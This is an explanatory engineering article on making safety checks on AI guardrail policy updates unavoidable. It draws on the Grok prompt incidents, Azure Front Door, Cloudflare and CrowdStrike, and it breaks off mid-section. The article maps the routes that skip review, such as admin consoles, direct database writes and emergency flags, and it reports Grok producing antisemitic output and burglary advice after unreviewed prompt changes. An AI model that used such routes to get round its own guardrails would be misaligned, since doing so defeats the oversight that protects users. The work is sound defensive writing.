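# Making safety checks on AI policy updates impossible to bypass at the point of enforcement

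## What a guardrail policy is and how a change to it reaches a running system

A guardrail policy is any changeable rule or setting that limits what a deployed AI model or agent may say or do. An agent is a model that can also act by calling tools such as a search engine, a payment service or a command line. Companies use these policies because training does not prevent every harmful answer or action, and because each company has its own limits (for example, a ride-booking assistant should not give medical advice). The policies change often. Engineers loosen them when customers complain about refusals, tighten them when somebody finds a new attack, and occasionally switch one off to find a fault. Each of these changes is a policy update, and so is deleting a policy or restoring an older version.

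A bad policy update can do as much damage as a bad model, and it can reach live traffic within seconds. It matters where the safety check runs, because a check on one route into production doesn't catch updates that arrive by another.

### The forms a policy takes

| Form | What it is | A typical edit |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of every conversation | Delete the sentence that forbids medical advice |
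| Classifier with a threshold | A model that scores content, plus the score at which the filter blocks | Move the threshold |
| Filter list | Words, patterns or topics to block or allow | Remove an entry |
| Tool permission | A rule on which tools, files or commands an agent may use | Take a command off the deny list |
| Routing rule | A rule on which traffic goes to which model or check | Send fewer cases to the slow, careful reviewer |
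| Written policy read at run time | A prose definition of what is forbidden, which a safety model reads together with the content | Add an exception |

None of these edits requires retraining a model, and none requires a new software release if the company keeps the setting outside its program code. Small applications often have the system prompt written into a source file, so changing the prompt does require a new release. In May 2025, an edit to the prompt alone changed how xAI's chatbot Grok answered the public.

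A classifier's threshold is quick to change because it is one number in a configuration file, but changing the policy traditionally means retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that in the traditional method, people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier infers the dividing line from the labels without ever seeing the policy itself. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of openly available safety models, to avoid this retraining. The models read the developer's written policy when they classify content. With the internal counterpart, Safety Reasoner, OpenAI can change policies in production in less time than retraining would take.

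Reasoning from a written policy is flexible, but OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, and in some launches the reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to flag content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner reviews only what they flag. Even a slight change to this routing rule can alter which content gets reviewed, so it is also a change to the guardrail. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions in stages. On a benchmark of 1,220 actions, it sent only 502 to the last and most thorough stage, including 346 of the 352 unsafe actions.

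The wording of the policy matters just as much. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the guardrail that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents, in which a language model compares each message with lists of allowed and blocked intents. The researchers tested several versions of the policy text on the same messages, with no retraining between runs. With only a general description of the agent, the guardrail wrongly approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. A list of allowed intents brought that down to 9.9%, and one round of rewording brought it down to 4.7%. With only a list of blocked intents, the figure was 49.0%.

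### One update, from the edit to the first decision

Suppose a company runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Before each tool call, a filter scores how likely it is that somebody has manipulated the agent, from 0 to 1, and blocks the call if the score reaches 0.7. That threshold is realistic, since OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a check on agents' tool calls, uses 0.7 in its example configuration as the minimum score that triggers the check. The filter keeps blocking legitimate refunds, so an engineer raises the threshold to 0.9.

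The filter blocks a call with score *s* when *s* ≥ *θ*. Raising *θ* from 0.7 to 0.9 lets through all calls with 0.7 ≤ *s* < 0.9, which the filter used to block, and doesn't affect any others. This loosens the filter even though the number went up, so a hurried reviewer could easily mistake it for a tightening. The reviewer also can't tell from the number how many calls fall in that range, or how many of them are attacks. A format check doesn't help, since the setting accepts any value from 0.0 to 1.0.

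The engineer first edits a line in a policy file and submits the edit to the repository, the versioned store where the team keeps its files. Pal and colleagues report that engineers at Uber change a policy by cloning it and refining the clone, never by editing the policy in use. The system then copies the result into a snapshot that later edits cannot change.

The change then goes through review and automated tests. Validation is the set of checks a policy update must pass before it takes effect, and a gate is a step that blocks any update that has not passed them. In the example, a colleague reads the one-line change, and a test suite checks the new threshold against known attacks and known legitimate refunds. Uber requires an independent human review before every activation in production.

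A build job then packs the file into a policy bundle, a versioned package that goes to the enforcement points as one unit. Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that makes allow-or-deny decisions for other software, works this way. Its *Bundles* documentation describes the bundle as a compressed archive whose manifest can carry a revision label, such as the identifier of the repository commit it came from. The build job can also compute the bundle's digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if the bundle changes. A test system can then issue an attestation, which is a signed statement about the bundle with that digest, such as that it passed a named test.

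The bundle goes into a policy store, the server or database from which running systems fetch their policies. Uber, for example, keeps its agents' policies as versioned records in a database behind a management interface. Such a store can apply admission control, which checks every requested change before the store saves it.

The new policy then has to reach every running copy. In Open Policy Agent's example configuration, each copy checks the server for a new bundle every 10 to 20 seconds. Other systems are slower. Administrators of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use a web console to write its *Server-managed settings*, including a list of forbidden tool uses. Each client receives them from Anthropic when it next starts or at its next hourly poll. Until every copy has updated, some block at 0.7 and others at 0.9.

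A cautious company rolls out a new policy gradually. Uber first runs the policy in shadow mode, in which the system applies it to real traffic and records the resulting decisions without acting on them. Engineers examine where those decisions differ from the active policy's, then enforce the new policy on a limited share of traffic before it replaces the active one.

The bundle then reaches the enforcement point, the running component that applies the policy to a request, an answer or an agent's action. Open Policy Agent swaps in the new policy without a restart and enforces it immediately. The enforcement point can also validate the bundle before the swap. If such a check breaks, the enforcement point can fail closed (refuse), fail open (let things through) or fail stale (continue on the last known good, the most recent version that loaded and ran without fault).

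When a refund request then comes in with a score of 0.82, the system pays it, although the filter would have stopped it a minute earlier. Uber logs the policy version with every decision, so an investigator could later trace the refund to the edit.

A much shorter route is for someone with administrator rights to open the store's management page and type 0.9 into the field. They may be following a break-glass procedure, which allows an emergency change outside the normal approvals, or they may just be in a hurry. Distribution, loading and the first decision then proceed exactly as before, and an enforcement point that checks only whether a policy is well-formed cannot distinguish this 0.9 from the reviewed one. The change is a bypass if it skipped a required check. The term covers any policy update that takes effect, or any request that is served, without such a check, whether by accident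 or on purpose.

A system's control plane accepts and distributes settings, and its data plane handles live traffic under them. Chen and colleagues took this division from computer networking and applied it to agents, with a control plane for policies and audit records and an "action plane" that checks each action just before it happens. When they installed new rules in the control plane, the rules took effect without any change to the agents, their models or their prompts, and the system handled 27 of 30 test cases correctly. The three failures came from how the rules matched particular actions, not from rules failing to arrive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an action that does not pass through the checkpoint goes unchecked. A bypass can therefore happen in either plane, when an unvalidated policy gets into the control plane or a request avoids the enforcement point in the data plane.

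### Why policy travels as data

Policy changes are kept separate from software deployment mainly for speed, because attackers change their methods in hours and a full software release can take days. OpenAI often launches a model under stricter policies than it expects to need and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in production. Because the policies start strict, these adjustments will often loosen them, so changes like the move from 0.7 to 0.9 are a normal part of running the system. Pal and colleagues describe separating policy changes from software deployment as essential to combining fast iteration with safety.

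At Uber, the fast path has its own tests, review and gradual rollout. Many companies built the fast path before adding these safeguards. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had two large outages in late 2025, and its *Code Orange* (2025) traces both to configuration changes that went to the whole network at once. Cloudflare's software releases had to pass several gates, first on employees' own traffic and then on growing shares of customers, with automatic reversal if something went wrong. Configuration changes skipped all of this. A new security rule, for instance, reaches 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. Both of the changes that led to the outages were to protective systems. One was an automatic update to a classifier that detects bots, and the other was made during work to shield customers from a newly discovered software flaw.

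Google had a similar failure on June 12, 2025. According to the company's report, quoted in Willison (2025), engineers had properly released new quota-checking code one region at a time, but the faulty part never ran during that rollout because it needed a policy change, which is data rather than code, to trigger it. When the policy change came, it contained blank fields, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds.

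Companies can close the gap between how they release code and how they release data. By May 2026 Cloudflare had built a system that packages configuration changes and releases them gradually, with health monitoring and automatic rollback. Such a system would help less with the refund filter. An outage raises the error rate at once, but a threshold of 0.9 crashes nothing and looks like an improvement to customers. Health monitoring would miss the change unless it also tracked the share of blocked calls.

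### Reference monitor and complete mediation

The demand for a check that nobody can bypass predates these systems. Anderson (1972) described it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that some of them were hostile. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two conditions.

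Anderson added that if the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. This applies directly to the management page in the example. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed to meet this requirement. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, even when it was working on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have fixed this, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

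Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave the second of Anderson's conditions its current name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and those are the phases in which guardrail systems tend to allow bypasses. Open Policy Agent, for example, can save its current bundle to disk and start from that copy when it cannot reach the server. This is sensible, but it lets a policy take effect without going through the control plane again. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of remembering the results of authority checks for a related reason, which is that someone has to update them when authority changes. If the security team withdraws its approval of 0.9 on Tuesday, a copy saved on Monday still contains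 0.9.

They also saw that the rules need protecting as much as the files do. To find out whether a user could read a file, they wrote, one has to ask whether that user may change the file's access list, then whether the user may change who may change it, and so on up. In the refund example, the object to protect is the threshold, and the access to check is permission to write to it. One has to ask who may edit the policy file, who may turn off the rule that requires a review, and who may direct the enforcement points to a different store.

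Modern guardrails have difficulty meeting Anderson's third condition. Uber's classifier, for example, has about 30 billion parameters, too many for anyone to analyse completely. The gate on policy updates can be much simpler because it does not have to judge content. It can be a program short enough to read in an afternoon, which compares a digest, verifies a signature and refuses the bundle if either check fails.

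## Why a review step before deployment can be skipped

Many teams rely on code review as their main check on policy updates. This works only if every update has to go through the repository. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, review did not stop three harmful changes to the chatbot Grok's instructions from reaching the public in 2025.

Grok answers people on the social network X who type "@grok" in a post, so its failures are immediately public. xAI is also fairly open about its prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits xAI with regularly publishing Grok's full system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed none for their frontier systems. Outsiders would have had a harder time spotting the same mistakes at those companies, so a clean public record at another lab is weak evidence that it avoided them.

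### Three changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, about a week after the release of Grok 3, users found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. A user's post in Latin Times places the instruction in the part of the prompt that returns search results. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, said that an employee had thought the change would help and had pushed it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

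It isn't clear that any check existed for the employee to skip. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that a former xAI engineer publicly asked whether people could change Grok's prompt without review, and another user answered that of course they could not. Babuschkin only wished that the employee had talked to him or asked for confirmation first, which sounds more like a custom than an enforced requirement.

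Users could find the line because xAI let them read the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) dates both their reports and xAI's confirmation to February 23, but xAI did not say when the change had gone live. The company reverted it at once. Babuschkin announced no new check and said that "the system is working as it should". That is accurate only if the system includes users who read the prompt after it has taken effect. Users can't check a classifier threshold this way, because it never appears in a conversation.

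At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok reply bot on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's salary. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorized and said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

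New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI restored the earlier prompt, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the off-topic replies stopped within a few hours. The change may have lasted longer. On May 15 Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, an answer xAI attributed to the same change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. xAI's statement gives a start time for the change but no end time.

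xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, and to add "checks and measures" so that employees could not change the prompt without review. Publication and monitoring catch a bad prompt only once it is live. The added checks could have stopped one beforehand, but xAI did not describe them. On July 21 a group of senators and representatives asked the company what they were, in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). By then Grok had failed again.

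On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, xAI had updated what it called an "upstream code path", which is software that runs before the bot produces its answer. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a thread in which xAI said the update had unexpectedly brought in a set of deprecated instructions, old text that the bot was no longer supposed to use.

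A Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces more of the thread, including the text that the code appended. According to that text, the bot was not afraid to offend politically correct people, should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and should reply "just like a human". xAI's engineers experimented with the text and blamed these lines in particular. They found that the instruction to follow a post's tone led the bot to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread it was replying to.

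xAI had a more elaborate check in July than the code review it mentioned in May. Before connecting a new model to the bot, the company tests the model alone. It then tests the bot from end to end, including its specialised system prompt. In the thread, xAI described these tests as steps in the release of a new model or of changes to the bot, and did not say whether anyone had run them on the upstream update. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, wrote to lawmakers in August that the company conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok. In the same letter, as Jewish Insider reported, Lim called the fault a bug that "deviated sharply from the rigorous processes" the company uses. Perhaps nobody counted the upstream update as an update to Grok, so the tests never ran. Or they ran and missed the problem. Only the former would be a bypass, and it calls for a different repair from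 a weak test.

The update was live for about 16 hours. xAI's staff noticed bad answers on the morning of July 8 and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. The company had promised a round-the-clock team in May, but if that team was working by then, it did not notice the problem until morning. xAI deleted the appended text, rebuilt the surrounding system, and replayed the posts that had set the bot off. It said it had added monitoring and "pre-release processes", and it promised to publish the bot's new prompt. Some of the damage outlasted the update. A week later xAI reported that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had been searching the web and finding the "MechaHitler" meme, so the company changed the prompt again.

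The published prompts would have misled anyone looking for the cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the July 4 weekend xAI had openly told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), published on the morning of July 8, covered another new instruction, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The developer Simon Willison first guessed that those lines were the cause. But as he pointed out in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, the sentence xAI later blamed, about not being afraid to offend, appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. In May, Newsday had quoted a published instruction that made Grok "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority, and the same wording returned in the text appended in July. At least some of the July text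 was therefore an old prompt that had come back into use without anyone choosing to roll back.

Willison cites the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a few lines of text explain the outburst. Bicking argued that a prompt tweak can't push other models into Nazism, so xAI's approach to model safety must be looser. Lim denied that the underlying model was at fault. If Bicking is right, a safer model would have limited the harm, but the old instructions would still have reached the bot by the same route.

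xAI's public statements from 2025 leave large gaps. The company did not name the person behind the May change, publish the exact text, or explain how the change got past review. For July it did not say what the upstream update was for or who approved it. Its guardrails may also include settings other than the prompt. The Decoder reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. Retraining on the server could have done this, and a review of prompt edits would not have covered it. When somebody asked for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied, "Good point."

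### Finding the routes around a check

Whether an update can avoid a check depends on the routes from policy writers to the enforcement point, where a writer is anyone or anything that can originate a policy update. We can draw these routes as a graph, with a dot for every person, program and store that can hold or change a policy, and an arrow wherever a policy can pass from one to another. The graph also has a starting dot *s*, with an arrow to every writer. The dot *e* is the enforcement point.

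In graph theory, a dot *d* dominates *e* if every path from *s* to *e* passes through *d*. A check is unavoidable exactly when it sits at such a dot. We can test this by erasing *d* and its arrows, since any path that still leads from *s* to *e* is a bypass.

In the refund example, the reviewed route runs through the repository, the test pipeline and the policy store to the enforcement point. Removing the test pipeline would break this route, but an administrator could still use the store's management page, so the pipeline does not dominate the enforcement point. Better tests in the pipeline would not close the route through the management page.

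A company can use several checks instead of a single one at a dominating dot, as long as every path meets at least one of them. For instance, it could put one check in the pipeline and another behind the management page. But it then has to find every path and keep the list complete. If a team adds a support tool next year that can write to the store, the tool will have no check, and nobody will notice until it causes a problem. A check at a dominating dot would cover the new tool from the start, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the policy or how it got there.

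Besides the repository and the management page, most systems have routes that their designers seldom think of as ways to change policy:

- Someone with the database password can write to the store's tables directly and skip the software in front of them.
- An emergency flag, such as "refund filter off", often sits in a separate service that the enforcement point consults on its own.
- A rollback brings back an old version, which passed whatever tests existed at the time.
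- A built-in default is a policy inside the program's own code, for use when no other policy arrives.
- Other code can alter the policy after the enforcement point has loaded it, as could happen with a prompt that software assembles in stages.

The table below compares four places for a check. "At load" means that the enforcement point itself checks each policy before using it.

| Route | Author's machine | Test pipeline | Policy store | At load |
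|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository merge | Only if the author runs it | Yes, if nobody can override it | Yes | Yes |
| Admin console | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct database write | No | No | Only if the database itself runs the check | Yes |
| Emergency flag | No | No | Only if the flag lives in the store | Only if the flag goes through the loader |
| Rollback | No | Only the original run | Only if the store checks old versions again | Yes, if the old version comes back through the loader |
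| Built-in default | Only if the author runs it | Only if release tests cover the default | No | Only if the default goes through the loader |
| Code that alters the policy after loading | Only if the author tests the final text | Only if the tests use the final text | No | No |

The check on the author's machine is the weakest. It helps a careful engineer catch a slip, but the engineer can turn it off, and it doesn't run on changes from other sources. A check at the policy store is much stronger, because changes from both the management page and the pipeline go through the store. A check at loading covers the most routes, because a policy normally has to be loaded into the enforcement point before it can affect anything.

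Meeting the conditions in the last column takes some engineering. The team has to treat a flag or a default as a policy and send it through the same loader as everything else. If an enforcement point checks its downloaded policies but reads "filter off" from somewhere else, the route people use when they are in a hurry remains unchecked.

The last row also requires checking the policy after the last piece of code that can change it. For a system prompt, that means checking the finished text just before the model receives it. Comparing that text with one approved digest won't work if the text differs from user to user. Grok's system prompt, for example, began with the user's name, handle and location, according to a security researcher's report that Willison summarised in 2024. A workable check would use an approved template with marked slots for such details, and reject the prompt if anything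 outside the slots differed from the template. It would also have to limit what can go into a slot, since the same researcher showed that an attacker could write instructions that took effect only for a user with a particular name.

### How the Grok incidents fit

In the May incident, someone may have merged the change into the repository without the required approval, or may have written it to a later system that the review did not cover. xAI would need to remove someone's power to override the review to close the first route, but no tightening of the review would close the second. A check at load that required proof of approval would have stopped the change in either case, provided that the person could not produce the proof alone.

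The February case is less clear. If xAI had no rule that a second person must approve a prompt, a check at load would have had nothing to enforce until the company made one. A loader that checked only the format would have accepted the line about Musk and Trump.

The July incident is the hardest case for checking at load. If the upstream code appended the old instructions after the bot had loaded its prompt, a check on the prompt file would have found nothing wrong. xAI has not published enough to establish the order of events. A check on the finished text would have caught the added lines in either order. An end-to-end test of the upstream update might also have caught them, but only if someone had run one.

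The earlier checks are still useful. A test pipeline can run a new prompt through thousands of conversations, which would take far too long to do at the enforcement point just before the prompt loads. If the pipeline finds a mistake, an engineer can also fix it before a customer sees it. It makes sense to run the long tests early and have the enforcement point quickly confirm that the exact policy it is loading passed them.

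### What if somebody changes the check itself?

The enforcement point is software, and anybody who can release a new version of it can delete the check. In the graph, this person has an arrow that leads to *e* without passing through the loader. Adding a check on releases doesn't remove the problem, because some people can change that check too. Saltzer and Schroeder found the same regress in access lists. An administrator who can exempt a policy in the gate's settings can also bypass the check, without changing the code.

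The objection shows that a check at load can be bypassed, but not by a policy update alone. This narrower guarantee is still useful because a person who wants to skip the check must change software, which usually takes longer and often has to pass more release checks, as it did at Cloudflare before the 2025 outages. Changes to the check should also be rare. A team may adjust thresholds every week, but it has little reason to edit the code that verifies them, so several people can examine each edit to that code.

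The protection is weakest against people who control both the policies and the software. In July 2025 a group of House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the version of Grok it was buying. A check inside xAI's software could not rule this out if Musk could order the check removed. The Pentagon would be better protected if it ran the enforcement point itself and controlled releases of that software, though it would still depend on xAI for the model.

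The July incident is also a reason not to assume that software releases are safe. According to xAI, an ordinary code update changed the bot's instructions without anybody attacking or disabling a check. A team that moves its gate into the enforcement point therefore has to test any release that can alter the final prompt as if it were a policy update.

### What if there are many enforcement points?

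A large company has many enforcement points, and a check at one protects only that one. xAI said the July fault was confined to the bot's "integration layer" on X and did not affect other services that rely on Grok models. That separation also means a repair to the bot's software does not automatically reach the other services.

Suppose that twelve teams each build their own enforcement point, and each team has an independent 5% chance of leaving out the check. The chance that at least one enforcement point lacks it is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The risk comes from separate products, old versions that nobody has retired, and software that customers run on their own machines. Running a thousand copies of one program adds no more risk than running one, because either all the copies contain the check or all of them lack it. A company can reduce the risk by giving all its teams the same loader.

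The argument for checking at load still holds for each enforcement point, since no earlier check covers as many of the routes by which a policy can reach it. But the company can no longer say that its policies are safe because one loader is safe. It needs a list of its enforcement points, and keeping one requires some of the bookkeeping that a dominating check was supposed to avoid. This list should be shorter than a list of everyone and everything able to write a policy, and it changes less often.

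A single check in the policy store covers every enforcement point that gets its policies there, including those with a faulty loader or none at all. The store can also refuse to send policies to software that doesn't prove it is running an approved loader. But a direct database write can skip the store's check, and an enforcement point can get its policy from somewhere else, so the check at load is still needed.

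## Validating a policy when the enforcement point loads it

The enforcement point keeps serving traffic while it checks a new policy, so the check has to be quick, and the old policy has to stay in force until the new one passes. Suppose the refund filter is running version 41 of its policy, with a threshold of 0.7, when version 42 arrives. A careful loader would take these steps:

1. Fetch the bundle into a staging area that no live request reads from.
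2. Compute the bundle's digest and compare it with the approved digest.
3. Parse the bundle strictly, with the same parser as the live filter, and reject any field that is unknown, missing, repeated or out of range.
4. Load the bundle in an isolated process that runs the same software as the live filter, and put a few dozen sample requests with known answers through it.
5. Swap in version 42 atomically, which means in a single operation that either happens completely or not at all.
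6. Report the digest of the version now in force to the control plane.
7. Record version 42 as the last known good once it has run without fault for a set period.

If any of the first four steps fails, the loader stops, keeps version 41 and reports the refusal.

The approved digest in step 2 has to come from a source that people with write access to the policy store can't change. Otherwise, they could replace the bundle and the digest together. The loader should also read the bundle only once and use that copy for both checking the digest and parsing. If it opened the file again for parsing, somebody could replace the file between the two reads, and the loader would enforce a policy whose digest it never checked.

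Strict parsing matters because many parsers skip whatever they don't recognise. If an engineer types "treshold", a lenient loader ignores the line, and the filter uses its built-in default without reporting an error. A file that sets the threshold twice, first to 0.7 and then to 0.9, is more dangerous. Some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last, so a reviewer's tool could show 0.7 while the filter blocks at 0.9.

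The swap has to be atomic because the parts of a policy depend on each other. Suppose version 43 moves the ban on refunds above $500 from a filter list to a tool permission. An enforcement point that updated the list first would briefly not enforce the ban at all. A request already in progress can finish under the old version, but for an agent, a request should mean a single tool call. An agent's task can run for hours, and if the whole task kept the policy it started with, a tightened threshold would not apply until the task finished.

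### How Azure Front Door loads a change

Microsoft has published a detailed account of a system that works much like this. The system, Azure Front Door, is a network of servers at more than 210 sites between the public internet and its customers' websites. It routes traffic and applies each customer's firewall rules, so many of the changes it distributes are to protective rules.

*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes how the speed of a rollout depends on the type of change. New software takes two to three weeks to reach every site. Shared security data, such as attack signatures, goes out daily in stages, with more than 12 hours of waiting to see whether anything breaks. A customer's own configuration, including its firewall rules, used to reach every site in 5 to 10 minutes. Two outages in October 2025 began with customer configuration.

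The control plane accepts a customer's change and translates it into internal metadata. A protection system called ConfigShield then releases the metadata in stages, first to a few canary sites and then to progressively larger groups. Before each new stage, ConfigShield checks that error rates and response times have stayed within strict limits at the sites that already have the change. When the rollout is complete, the system saves the configuration as the last known good version, which an automatic rollback can restore.

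On each server, a translator program converts the metadata into binary files. A master process loads these files and manages a group of worker processes, which handle the customers' traffic. *Azure Front Door*, a follow-up post by Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), describes how the files are loaded. The new files go into a staging area for validation, and an atomic swap then brings them into use. Requests in progress finish on the old files. After the server reports success to the deployment system, the master frees the old files' memory.

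Before the outages, this design already had staging, validation, an atomic swap and a report back. It had no isolated process for trying a change first, and as soon as the rollout ended, it recorded the configuration as good.

### The outage of October 29, 2025

On October 29, a sequence of configuration changes passed through two versions of the control-plane software and produced metadata that the servers could not handle properly. At first, the master processes loaded the files, the workers used them without trouble, and the servers reported success. The health checks passed at every stage, so the change spread worldwide and overwrote the last known good snapshot.

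The fault appeared only when the master processes began to clean up the old files. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the cleanup code had a bug in its reference counting, which tracks whether anything still uses a piece of memory. The master processes crashed, and at that time a master's crash took down all the workers on its server. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, observed from outside that servers were refusing connections outright, rather than slowing down gradually as overloaded servers would. According to a Microsoft statement quoted in The Stack, traffic shifted unevenly onto the healthy servers as others failed, which spread intermittent failures even to regions that were still partly working.

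The disruption lasted nearly nine hours. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* records that Microsoft blocked all further configuration changes at 17:30 UTC and began deploying a last known good configuration ten minutes later, but did not confirm recovery for customers until 00:05. Restarting a server was slow because another defect had invalidated its local cache of translated files. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the translator then had to fetch and convert hundreds of thousands of customer configurations again, which took about 4.5 hours. Microsoft kept customer changes blocked until November 5 while it added safeguards, so a customer that needed a new firewall rule that week could not have deployed it through Front Door.

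Microsoft has given two accounts of why its protections failed. Its first review, quoted by InfoQ, attributed the failure to "a software defect that allowed deployments to bypass safety validations". In the December account, the validations ran and the change passed them. The right repair depends on whether changes skipped the checks, in which case that route has to be closed, or the checks finished too early and should wait for more of the work. The December account is more convincing because it identifies the exact step that crashed and fits Microsoft's main repair, which makes servers finish all the processing of a change before they report success. The two accounts may also describe the same defect, if the first review used "bypass" loosely for bad metadata that the checks failed to recognise. On the December account, the October 29 outage was not a bypass in the sense used here, unlike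 the October 9 outage, when engineers went around ConfigShield during a manual cleanup.

The snapshot was damaged because the system labeled a configuration "good" once its rollout finished, and a rollout could finish before a slow fault appeared. Microsoft has since made it easier to return to any earlier snapshot. A guardrail team can likewise keep several old versions and wait before promoting a new one, as in step 7.

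Reporting success too early caused trouble in another Microsoft service eleven months later, on September 30, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*. The incident involved gateways that connect customers' own networks to Azure. The gateways came in redundant pairs so that one could work while the other restarted for an update. But the system marked a restarted gateway as healthy before it had recovered its configuration, and the update moved on to its partner, which left some customers with two running gateways and no configuration on either. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts to fetch their configuration, the gateways fell back on locally stored copies and reconnected. In the load procedure, the report in step 6 should therefore come from the processes that make the decisions, after they have started using the new policy, and not merely confirm that the file has arrived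 or that the program is running.

### Food Taster

After the October outages, Microsoft added a process called Food Taster to every Front Door server to load each change before the live processes do. It handles no customer traffic, so customers aren't affected if it crashes. Food Taster parses and validates the new configuration and does any other risky work before returning a result. The master loads the same configuration and instructs the workers to follow only after Food Taster returns "Config OK". If Food Taster fails, the master and the workers never receive the change.

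Microsoft also made a change so that the workers keep serving traffic on the last known good configuration if a bad one gets past Food Taster and crashes the master. The workers cannot accept new changes until the master recovers.

In January 2026, Microsoft's engineers tested the arrangement by injecting faulty customer configurations. Tiwari and colleagues report that Food Taster crashed as expected, the system halted the update within about 5 seconds, and no customer traffic was affected. The drill shows that a crash in Food Taster stops the update, but it is weak evidence about faults that nobody has thought of, because the engineers chose faults they expected to cause a crash. Such drills are useful because a gate that has accepted every change for a year may have stopped checking. A guardrail team could run a similar drill each month by sending out a policy with a threshold of 1.5,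 which is outside the permitted range, and confirming that every enforcement point refuses it.

Immediately after the outage, Microsoft added stages and longer waits to the rollout, which raised the time for a customer's change to reach every site from 5–10 minutes to about 45. By March 2026, with Food Taster running on every server, the time had fallen to about 20 minutes. The final post in the series, collected in Microsoft's *azure front door*, reports that all the repairs are complete and that the time has returned to its level before the outages. This suggests that a check at load need not make updates slower overall, because the local test takes seconds and allowed Microsoft to shorten the much longer waits between stages.

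Slow rollouts also delay corrections. When a rollout took about 20 minutes, Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)* warned customers that a second change would queue until the first had finished, so the two would take about 40 minutes in total. If updates to the refund filter queued in this way, an engineer who noticed a mistaken 0.9 one minute after submitting it would need almost 40 minutes to restore 0.7 everywhere. A queue for policy updates should let someone cancel a rollout in progress.

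A server also loads a policy when it restarts, so the copy saved on its disk needs the same checks as a fresh download. Front Door now validates each customer's saved configuration before using it. If one fails, the server discards and rebuilds only that configuration, whereas some crashes used to make it discard the whole cache. At startup, workers now load only the configurations of customers who are usually active at that site, and they load any other when a request for it arrives. A faulty configuration can therefore harm only the workers that have loaded it. A company that enforces a separate guardrail policy for each of its business customers could limit the damage from a bad policy in the same way.

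### Why the test needs the live software

Both Food Taster and step 4 run a new policy through the software that will enforce it. A separate validator that works from a description of the format would be simpler to build and could run once in a central place. The security company CrowdStrike had such a validator in July 2024, but it did not prevent an update from crashing customers' Windows machines.

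CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs on those machines and looks for signs of an attack. The company sends out new detection rules as data, separately from its software releases. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), two different programs handled each file of rules. The Content Validator checked it before release, and the Content Interpreter read it on the customer's machine.

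In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule for attacks that abuse communication between Windows programs. The file that defined this type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The company's tests missed the mismatch because every test rule had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter did not need to read the missing value. The first few rules CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there, and they worked.

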